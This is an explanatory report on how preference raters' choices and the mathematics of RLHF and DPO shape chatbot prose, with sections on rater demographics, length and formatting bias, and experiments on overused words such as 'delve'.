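# How the Language and Norms of Preference Raters Enter AI Models

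## How rater choices train a chatbot, and who the raters are

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. To turn such a program into an assistant, companies add a second phase of training, in which they pay people to read competing answers to the same question and mark the better one. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers or evaluators; this report uses "raters" for all of them.

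Chatbot prose has become easy to recognise because it is rather formal and orderly, and it often uses a few words such as "delve". One popular explanation is that this style comes from the raters, some of whom live in countries where English is used more at school and in the office than at home. A related worry is that the model might also learn the raters' sense of what is polite, offensive or prudent. Assessing either claim requires knowing how raters' choices affect a model's output and who the raters are.

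### From base model to assistant

Developers call the product of the first phase a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it answered that the pumpkin, being a strong magnet, pulls the cannonball in. In another, GPT-3 was given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced several more requests for stories.

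Training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually starts with imitation. Contractors write good answers to a collection of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them. For the pumpkin, a contractor might write that it would burst and scatter pulp and seeds. OpenAI used about 13,000 such prompts. Meta stopped at 27,540 example answers for its 2023 chat model, according to the model's paper, *Llama 2* (2023).

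Rating begins now that the model can write several passable answers to the same prompt. Suppose it gives two answers about the pumpkin. Answer A is "It'll explode. A cannonball carries far more energy than a pumpkin can absorb." Answer B is "It is difficult to predict the exact outcome, as several factors should be considered. However, the pumpkin is likely to be destroyed." A rater who values directness picks A, while one who learned at school that careful people qualify their statements and write "it is" in full may well pick B. The resulting record, a piece of preference data, contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. Training on it therefore cannot distinguish a liking for caution from a liking for full verb forms or a belief that B is more accurate.

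Companies have collected such records in different ways. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it gave harmful advice. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documentation of six model families, notes that the InstructGPT paper mentions no special use of those labels. Meta's raters wrote the prompt, chose between two answers, and marked how much better the winner was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. Anthropic's early raters held a conversation with the model and picked one of two replies at each turn.

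Developers can't pay people to judge every answer a model writes during training, so they train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the InstructGPT project, the last step ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human judgement, because the reward model had taken the raters' place. If the reward model has learned to score answers like B slightly higher, it does so on every prompt, including thousands that no rater saw.

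A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the pairs, making winning answers more probable and losing ones less. It doesn't use a separate reward model or the reinforcement learning that follows, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, but it depends just as much on the raters' choices.

### Where a style or a norm can get in

Raters are only one of several possible sources for any habit that a finished assistant shows. There are at least five.

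- The pretraining text. A base model can already produce legal prose, forum slang and school essays, because its training data contained them. Post-training raises some of these registers and lowers others.
- The example answers. Here a contractor's own sentences go into training word for word. They may also be an editor's sentences: Meta's reviewers could correct grammar and spelling, and rework structure, cohesiveness and style, before they approved an answer.
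- The developers' written instructions, which tell both the writers and the raters what a good answer looks like.
- The raters' own tastes, wherever the instructions leave room for them.
- AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers in place of a person, usually against principles that the developers have written.

A rater who chooses between two answers cannot introduce a word that appears in neither. The choice can only make the model more likely to repeat something it already writes. So if a regional word reached a chatbot through ratings alone, the model must first have produced it, and raters must then have favoured the answers that contained it. Raters who can edit answers can also add new words. Anthropic's early interface let raters rewrite a reply, and Meta's raters for Llama 3 could edit the winning answer, with the edited version then ranked above both originals.

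InstructGPT's real answer to the pumpkin prompt resembled B. It began by calling the outcome impossible to predict accurately, listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, and only then allowed that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions to raters. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they think raters therefore rewarded hedging, which the reward model picked up. They did not test this by changing the instruction, but they were in a better position than most to guess. An observer could easily attribute the hedging to cautious raters instead.

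### What raters are told, and whose judgement they give

In the instructions it published with InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Its guidance on helpfulness was to favor clear language, avoid long or rambling answers, and not assume that "football" means the American game. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluation, when OpenAI had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, but while they were producing the training data, it had them put helpfulness first.

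The customer-assistant rule suggests a polite service register, but the excerpt doesn't cover contractions, formality or variety of English, so each rater has to supply those details from experience. Good service may sound different in Manila than in Chicago, and a regional norm could enter the model this way without anybody intending it.

Other developers used different criteria. Meta asked its writers for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. Chalkidis found conciseness on Alibaba's list for its Qwen 2.5 models, and "engagement, and style" among the stated aims of preference training for Qwen 3. Anthropic's researchers were the least prescriptive in 2022, when they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

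Coyne sorts these practices by the role they give the rater. In the first role, extension, the rater tries to answer as the designers would if they had the time, and designers who disagree can overrule the judgement. In the second, evidence, the rater reports on something independent of the designers' views, either a fact (is this answer true?) or a community's opinion (would people here find this offensive?). In the third, authority, raters who form a representative sample of the public have some right to decide how the system behaves, much as a legislature does, whether or not the designers agree.

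The role raters play determines how developers should choose and check them. For extension, developers should choose people who agree with the designers and test their answers against the designers' own. For evidence, they need experts on questions of fact and a representative pool on questions of public opinion. For authority, the raters' claim to decide rests entirely on random or representative selection, so dropping people for disagreement would destroy it. By these criteria, Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. The clearest cases of authority are research proposals such as jury learning, in which a developer decides explicitly which groups' judgements count and in what proportion.

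Real projects mix the roles, and Coyne considers several of the mixtures incoherent. Raters told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" are not told whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the community's or their own. Different raters will choose differently, so the data will mix judgments made by different standards.

The scheme was made for questions of harm and helpfulness, but it is also useful for style. A regional preference for "it is" over "it's" is an error if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but a legitimate vote if they speak for a public. In practice, wording seems to fall outside all three roles. Raters can't extend the designers' judgement on contractions if the designers never stated one, and no project described here asked raters to report on, or to decide, which English the model should write.

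### Who has done the rating

The earliest documented teams of raters were small and closely managed. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers hired and trained their own raters, 21 of whom answered a voluntary survey. They came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates by having them label sensitive passages, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts, and favoured those who agreed with its researchers about 75 percent of the time or more. Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had about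 one person each, and nobody reported being Nigerian or Kenyan. Fifty-three percent of respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, though Chalkidis cites this figure as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia. About half the team did not answer the survey, so these percentages describe only a handful of people.

A few raters could still affect the model. The preference data covered some 33,000 prompts, or about 800 per person if the raters shared them evenly, and to save money OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had absorbed the quirks of its own raters. They hired a second group that had produced no training data, and it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted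 the preferences of the raters they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6 percent. So the reward models had mostly learned tastes that the raters shared. But the second group came from the same two vendors, and neither check would have detected a habit common to the whole labour pool.

Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's raters in the same year all worked from the United States, at first through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and later also through Upwork. About 68 percent were White. Anthropic picked the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement. Two of the leading companies drew their raters from largely different countries, which is a problem for any account that attributes the common style of early chatbots to raters of one nationality.

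Education varied much less. Around 90 percent of OpenAI's survey respondents had an undergraduate or master's degree, as did more than 70 percent of Anthropic's raters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats a good education and excellent English as normal requirements for the job. If raters did push models towards formal prose, the cause may be habits common among graduates, regional habits, or both.

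Meta's selection process favoured careful writers even more. *Llama 2* describes four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed 90 percent on its first part to continue. The second covered sensitive topics, ranking and writing. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote at least six full responses. Chalkidis thinks these tests were for the people who wrote example answers, and doubts that they applied to raters. But *Llama 2* presents them as the entry requirement for its various data collection tasks, and two of the four include ranking, so they probably applied to both groups. The paper does not specify which variety of English the grammar test used as its standard, or where the candidates lived.

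Projects in other languages have explicitly required raters to be proficient. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, asked freelance applicants to find and fix mistakes of grammar, syntax and wording in sample answers. It then gave freelancers only neutral prompts and reserved controversial ones for people affiliated with NASK, the Polish institute that ran the recruitment. Freelancers could therefore influence how the model writes far more than what it treats as acceptable. *MENLO* (2025), which measures how native-like model answers sound in 47 languages, used three vendor raters per language, recruited when possible from places where the language is commonly spoken.

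#### Remotasks, Sama and the specialists

Much of the public argument is about Remotasks, a website run by Scale AI where freelancers took on small paid jobs. The African's *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023) describes how such platforms enlist people in the Global South as independent contractors, outside minimum-wage rules, and quotes a labour researcher in Manila who sees "a total absence of standards". Nigerians also worked on Remotasks until Scale AI closed off access there, at some point between Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, uses that closure as a natural experiment on the models' English. Chooi assumes that Nigerians on Remotasks rated answers for Llama 2, and infers this from Scale AI's wide use in the industry and Meta's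 later purchase of 49 percent of the company. Meta's paper does not name its vendors.

Kenya features in the debate largely because of a different job, labelling toxic text. In November 2021 OpenAI began to send tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some described child abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Workers labelled the snippets so that OpenAI could build a detector for toxic text, which could also help to clean the training data of later models. Their labels could affect which subjects a chatbot avoids, but their taste in sentences could not shape its prose, because the work that journalists reported in 2023 did not involve choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The Sama project is evidence about working conditions and content filters, though popular accounts often confuse it with preference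 rating and cite it as evidence about style. Kenyans may have rated answers on other projects, and Chooi lists Kenya with Nigeria and the Philippines among the countries with known communities of data workers.

By 2025 and 2026 companies were also paying professionals to do this work. Course slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2026), list doctors, lawyers and linguists beside the crowdworkers of Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, and describe the experts as costly, scarce and suited to specialised tasks. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, discusses this new tier of "expert" labour, and the essay's editor credits it with many recent advances. There is little evidence of how large the shift is. If it is large, raters' professions may affect a chatbot's style as well as their countries, because a lawyer in Ohio and a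 lawyer in Lagos may write more like each other than like their neighbours.

### What companies do not disclose

The details above come mostly from papers published between 2020 and 2023. Chalkidis looked for answers to the same ten questions in the documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, covering models released up to August 2025, and found few or none after the first generation. In those documents, OpenAI says nothing about how it hired raters for GPT-4 and its successors or what their backgrounds were. Google says it pays attention to gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't make clear whether these include preference rating. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contain no information on raters. Meta didn't report the number or demographics of its raters for Llama 2, and added nothing about its raters for later models. In its documents for Claude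 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic confirms that workers on several outside platforms select preferred outputs, but doesn't say who or where they are.

The preference data is as hard to get as the raters' demographics. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 work, but none of the other five model families came with public preference data, so outsiders cannot check which words or tones their raters favoured. The workers could provide some of this information, but the Communications Workers of America reports that restrictive non-disclosure agreements keep North American data workers from speaking freely. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* likewise describes the labelling platforms as lacking transparency. For the chatbots that most people use today, nobody outside the companies can match a stylistic habit to the people who might have rewarded it, so researchers have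 to work backwards from the chatbots' output.

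## How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Raters who like one wording only slightly more than another can produce a model that uses it nearly all the time. This happens because of the arithmetic of preference learning, which turns raters' choices into scores and then uses the scores to change the model. It is therefore risky to infer how strongly raters prefer a wording from how often a chatbot uses it.

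### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Each answer has a score, called its reward and written r below. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This curve is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Conversely, the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the choices in the preference data are as probable as possible under this formula.

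### From scores to a changed model

If developers trained the assistant to earn high rewards and nothing else, it would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than it was before training. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from where it began for a modest gain in reward.

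This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive as follows. They rewrite the objective so that it measures the distance between the trained model and one particular set of probabilities, plus a term that training can't affect. The distance is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. Those probabilities are

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

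where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one. Since A and B share the same Z, it drops out when they are compared:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

Training divides the reward gap implied by the raters' choices by β, which amplifies a slight preference. At β = 0.1, the model's log odds shift by ten times that gap.

DPO, the method that does without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z. They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r. Z cancels again, and the chance of choosing A becomes the logistic function of

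β × [ln(new(A) / start(A)) − ln(new(B) / start(B))]

Only the model's probabilities remain, so developers can adjust the model directly until it fits the recorded choices. If raters choose A with probability P, the fit is perfect when the bracket equals ln(P / (1 − P)) / β, which is the same shift the reward model would have produced. The two methods can still produce different models in practice, because the proof applies to the optimum, while real training has limited data and stops early.

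### A worked example

Suppose raters compare two wordings of the same answer and pick the first 52.4 percent of the time, as in an experiment on overused words. The odds are 52.4 to 47.6, or about 1.10, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of that, about 0.096. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of the favoured wording, and how often the model then uses it if these are its only two options.

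| β | Odds multiplied by | Used 1% of the time at first | Used 10% at first | Used 50% at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 22% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 43% | 87% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 55% | 93% | 99% |

The growth compounds like interest. The factor is 1.10 raised to the power 1/β, and this exponent is 10 in the first row and 50 in the last. If the model has several such habits and they are independent, each grows by its own factor at the same time.

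These values of β are realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04 for PPO, which would multiply the odds in the example by 11. But β can only be compared between projects if their rewards are on the same scale, and some developers rescale rewards during training.

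The example also assumes a perfect reward model. On one dataset, Singhal and colleagues' reward model agreed with the raters on only 61.5 percent of test pairs, so it could easily have missed or exaggerated a lean of 2.4 points. A reward model also starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it keeps some of that model's leanings.

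A more basic problem is that raters choose between whole texts without recording why, so their choices don't show how much of the 0.096 is due to a single word. The percentage also doesn't show how many raters share the preference. If one rater in twenty always picked the first wording and the rest chose at random, the result would also be roughly 52.4 percent.

### What choices cannot add, and what they reward by accident

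The formula multiplies a starting probability, so wording that the model almost never produces stays rare. Even at β = 0.02, a phrase that starts at one in ten thousand reaches only about 1 percent. In practice it may not get that far, because the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe takes its candidates from the starting model, and they will seldom contain the phrase.

Contractors' example answers have no such limit, so the two stages can work together. A few hundred example answers might raise a regional phrase from almost nothing to 1 percent, and a slight preference among raters could then raise it to 55 percent. Nobody has traced a particular word through both stages, but this is a more plausible way for an unusual word to enter a model than ratings alone. Candidate answers written by a different model can also bring in new wording. Rafailov and colleagues recommend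 that developers who reuse such data, but don't have the model that wrote it, first train their own model to imitate the winning answers.

Preference learning can also strengthen a feature that no rater preferred, if it tends to accompany something raters did prefer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily this happens when one model writes all the winning answers and another writes all the losing ones. Suppose the first model uses some feature in a share p of its answers and the second in a share q. Someone who guesses the winner from that feature alone, and tosses a coin when both answers have it or neither does, will be right with probability ½ + ½ × |p − q|. If the two models differ by 4.8 percentage points in how often they use a word, the guesser will therefore be right 52.4 percent of the time, even if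 the word played no part in choosing the winners. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not remove the effect.

In experiments from October 2026, Curci and colleagues studied a cheap way of making DPO data that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 have also used. It takes answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and labels the larger model's answer as the winner. In one such dataset, the winner was longer in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 55 percent in a dataset built from many models and ranked by an AI judge. The winners also differed in style. The researchers trained a simple classifier on answers to school mathematics problems, using eleven formatting features such as bold type and hash marks, but not length. For two pairs of models, it ranked a winning answer above a losing one 83 and 100 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

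Models trained on data from a single pair were about 27 percentage points better at telling winners from losers than models trained on the mixed dataset, yet they did worse on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions. This would be expected if they had learned style rather than quality. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models tested. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the style features and retrain, or measure whether the trained models' prose had changed. No human raters were involved, but a similar accident could happen with human ratings if the more accurate answers also tended to be more formal.

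### Length and formatting

The best-documented case of amplification is length, which researchers studied early because it is easy to measure. Singhal and colleagues used WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to a question. They chose the longer answer 55.7 percent of the time. The reward model trained on these choices exaggerated that slight preference before β had any effect. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. It had learned almost nothing from most of the pairs. In most of the few pairs it predicted confidently, the longer answer had won, and when it was confident and wrong, it had nearly always given the longer answer the higher score.

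Reinforcement learning then increased the average answer of a model with 7 billion parameters from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Within those groups the reward had hardly risen, and 98 percent of the gain came from longer answers. The share was smaller on two other datasets, at about 73 percent for synthetic conversations and 47 percent for technical questions ranked by upvotes. In another test, the researchers rewarded only closeness to a target length instead of using the reward model. An AI judge preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the model trained with the reward model.

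They also varied β. Tripling it to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula would predict. On the other two datasets it made almost no difference, so developers can't rely on β alone to limit a habit.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deliberately introduced a formatting bias into a public preference dataset. They removed the answers that contained lists or bold type, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had this formatting. They tested the reward model on pairs that also differed only in formatting. A model with no formatting bias would pick each version half the time.

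| Share of planted pairs | Picks the list | Picks the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

No real group of raters produces data this clean, where every planted pair reflects the same preference and nothing else explains the choice. The experiment therefore resembles a few raters applying a firm rule, such as always choosing the answer that writes "it is" in full, more than a slight preference shared by everyone. Still, it shows how little data such a rule would need to affect a model.

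Assistants trained with these reward models produced more lists and bold type than before, including the one whose reward model had no planted pairs. The effect was stronger when training went in rounds, with the model writing new answers for the reward model to score each time. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. The formula helps to explain this, because after every round the researchers also made the newly trained model the starting model, so the penalty for moving away began again from zero. In the worked example, three such rounds at β = 0.1 would each multiply the odds by 2.6, for a total increase of about 18 times.

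These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers have since tried to remove the preference for longer answers from their data, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and an incorrect one. The oldest model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also gave lower scores to answers that opened with "I'm not entirely sure", whereas Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their raters had rewarded hedging in InstructGPT. A bias can evidently reverse between generations of reward models, so a finding about early chatbots may not hold for current ones.

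### Familiar wording

Besides visible features such as length and lists, raters may favour text that reads the way they expect. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. Raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The weight on typicality, which the paper calls α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

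In the formula, such a preference raises the starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, and two equally good phrasings that began at 60 and 40 percent end at 69 and 31. As β gets smaller, the more common phrasing's share approaches 100 percent. The measured α doesn't fit directly into this calculation, because it comes from the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A typical answer may be more helpful because it is clearer, in which case raters were rewarding clarity.

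More preference data would not solve the problem. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a perfectly estimated reward will favor conventional text if the raters really prefer it.

Training on example answers can also make a model's outputs more alike, before any ratings are used. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked successive versions of one open model for poems and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 percent for diversity, the version trained on example answers 20.8 percent, and the version after DPO 10.8 percent. The larger drop came from training on examples. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that such training can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

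A preference for the familiar is a better explanation for chatbot prose being generic than for its odd words. It favours whatever the base model already found most likely, so on its own it should make rare or regional words rarer. It could make a word like "delve" more common only where that word was already the usual choice, such as in the opening of an essay. Elsewhere, the word would become more common only if raters preferred the word itself, if it happened to accompany a feature of good answers, or if example answers contained it.

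## Which words models overuse, and whether raters prefer them

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University ran the most direct test of whether raters like words such as "delve". They identified words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts, then ran two experiments in which people chose between texts with more and fewer of those words. In the first, people showed no clear preference. In the second, they chose the text with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time (the figure used in the worked example above), a weaker result than the published statistics suggest.

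### Twenty-one overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, used 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to compare how often each word appeared in 2020, before chatbots were common, and in early 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more frequent, some for obvious reasons, such as "omicron". Juzek and Ward worked down the list from the largest increase, crossing out words whose rise science or world events could explain, until they had 50 they could not explain.

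A sudden rise in a word's use doesn't prove that a chatbot caused it. "Mash", for instance, had become ten times more common, though ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They kept only the words that ChatGPT used significantly more often than the human authors had. The final list has 21 forms of 14 words: "delve" (four forms), "underscore" (three), "showcase" and "surpass" (two each), "advancements", "aligns", "boasts", "comprehending", "emphasizing", "garnered", "groundbreaking", "intricacies", "intricate" and "realm".

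The table gives occurrences per million words for some of them. Both models worked from the same summaries.

| Word | PubMed 2020 | PubMed 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183 | 23 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60 | 1,049 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163 | 316 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 319 | 408 |
| emphasizing | 8.30 | 41.27 | 138 | 368 |
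| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The last two columns show how quickly chatbots' word use changes. Between the two models, "delves" became eight times rarer and "underscores" 17 times more common. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that raters may have begun to mark "delve" down, or that the difference may come from the study's own method. Whatever the cause, the overuse of "delve" is specific to one generation of chatbots, so an explanation of chatbot style has to cover more than that word.

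### Searching for the cause

Juzek and Ward list six possible causes of the overuse, several of which could operate together: the pretraining text, the example answers, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, the genre of the request, and raters' feedback. Genre could matter because a model may associate scientific writing in particular with words like "intricate". They add that settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, could also contribute.

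Juzek and Ward could not inspect ChatGPT's pretraining text, so they looked at sources it probably included. "Delves" appears 3.2 times per million words in preprint abstracts, 0.8 times in a collection of mostly news text and 0.5 times in Wikipedia, compared with 183 in ChatGPT's abstracts. They conclude that pretraining text is probably not responsible. That holds for most of the list, but their figures contain exceptions. "Surpasses" is nearly three times as common in the preprint abstracts as in ChatGPT's, "boasts" is more common in the news collection, and "realm" is about equally common in preprints and in ChatGPT's output. For those words, the model may simply be using language from one kind of writing in another. They also searched several national varieties of English, and the next section covers the results.

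To examine architecture, they used the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They gave both models the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured per-word entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain what comes next.

| | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Post-training made Llama 2 more certain about both human and ChatGPT abstracts, but especially about ChatGPT's. Since the architecture was the same, the difference must come from the later training. The test doesn't show which stage of that training was responsible, or whether the overused words contributed, since ChatGPT's sentence structure could also have made its abstracts more predictable. And in Llama 3, the chat version's entropy was almost the same for human abstracts (1.174) as for ChatGPT's (1.165).

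### The first experiment

To test raters' preferences directly, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. Each participant judged five such pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version had the words. Removing careless responses left 607 choices to analyse, about 20 per pair.

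Participants slightly preferred the versions without the overused words, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.17). In half of the pairs, one version had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants preferred the other version by about 8 percentage points. In the remaining pairs, they preferred the version with the overused words by 1.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from no preference.

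Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing. They also blame their materials, because ChatGPT had to use the chosen words whether or not they fitted. One abstract about spinal injuries ends with the claim that the findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending" a relationship. A reader could reject that sentence as clumsy without objecting to any single word. In the slides for their conference talk on the paper, Juzek and Ward (2025) acknowledge that the experiment had "virtually no chance" of a conclusive result.

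### The second experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, produced their texts in a more natural way. They first compared the base version of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, with the "instruct" version, which has gone through post-training, including DPO. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had them write a continuation. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and all but one of them significantly more than the human authors had.

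Juzek and Ward then scored each word by dividing its percentage increase in frequency from the base model to the instruct model by 1,000. They had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords, kept the versions of 90 to 110 words, and added up the word scores in each. For every abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and they used the 30 pairs with the widest score gaps. Both texts in a pair therefore came from the same model, had nearly the same length and covered the same content, and the researchers had not forced any words into them.

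The scoring has two weaknesses. First, many of the percentages are unstable because a rate of 0.6 per million words represents only one or two uses in the base model's 2.3 million words. "Radar" ranked high only because several abstracts were about radar and the instruct model repeated the word. Second, a single "nuanced" is worth 8.3 points, while the high-scoring texts averaged 7.2, so that one word largely determines the score in some pairs.

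Juzek and Ward also discarded every text that contained any of the 21 words from their first study, because the public had begun to react against them. The second experiment therefore tested less famous words, and its result is not direct evidence about "delve", "intricate" or "underscore".

The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each judged 20 of the pairs. After exclusions, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 choices, 52.4 percent of them for the text with the higher score.

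### Is 52.4 percent different from chance?

Juzek and Ward report two tests that appear decisive, a chi-square test (p < 0.01) and a regression (z = 33.2, p < 0.001).

The chi-square test assumes that the 4,039 choices are independent, but they came from 213 people and covered only 30 pairs. Choices by the same person, or about the same pair, tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent choices would.

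The regression is meant to allow for this. Its estimate of the preference is 0.524. The z statistic is the estimate's distance from some reference value, divided by the standard error. If the reference value is zero, the standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158. But zero would mean that nobody ever chose the higher-scoring text, which is not a serious possibility. With no preference the figure would be one half, and measured from there

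z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

If people had no preference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 13 percent of the time, so the result is not significant by the usual standard.

The published z cannot be a comparison with one half, because that would require a standard error of 0.024 / 33.2, or about 0.0007, and even 4,039 independent coin tosses would have a standard error of 0.0079. The true uncertainty may also be greater than 0.0158, because the regression's estimated variance between participants, 0.104, would alone imply a standard error of about 0.022 with 213 people.

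With the smaller standard error, the 95 percent interval runs from about 49.3 to 55.5 percent. Under the amplification formula with β = 0.1, the lower end would make the favoured wording somewhat rarer, and the upper end would multiply its odds by nine. The experiment is therefore compatible both with no preference and with one large enough to explain the overused words.

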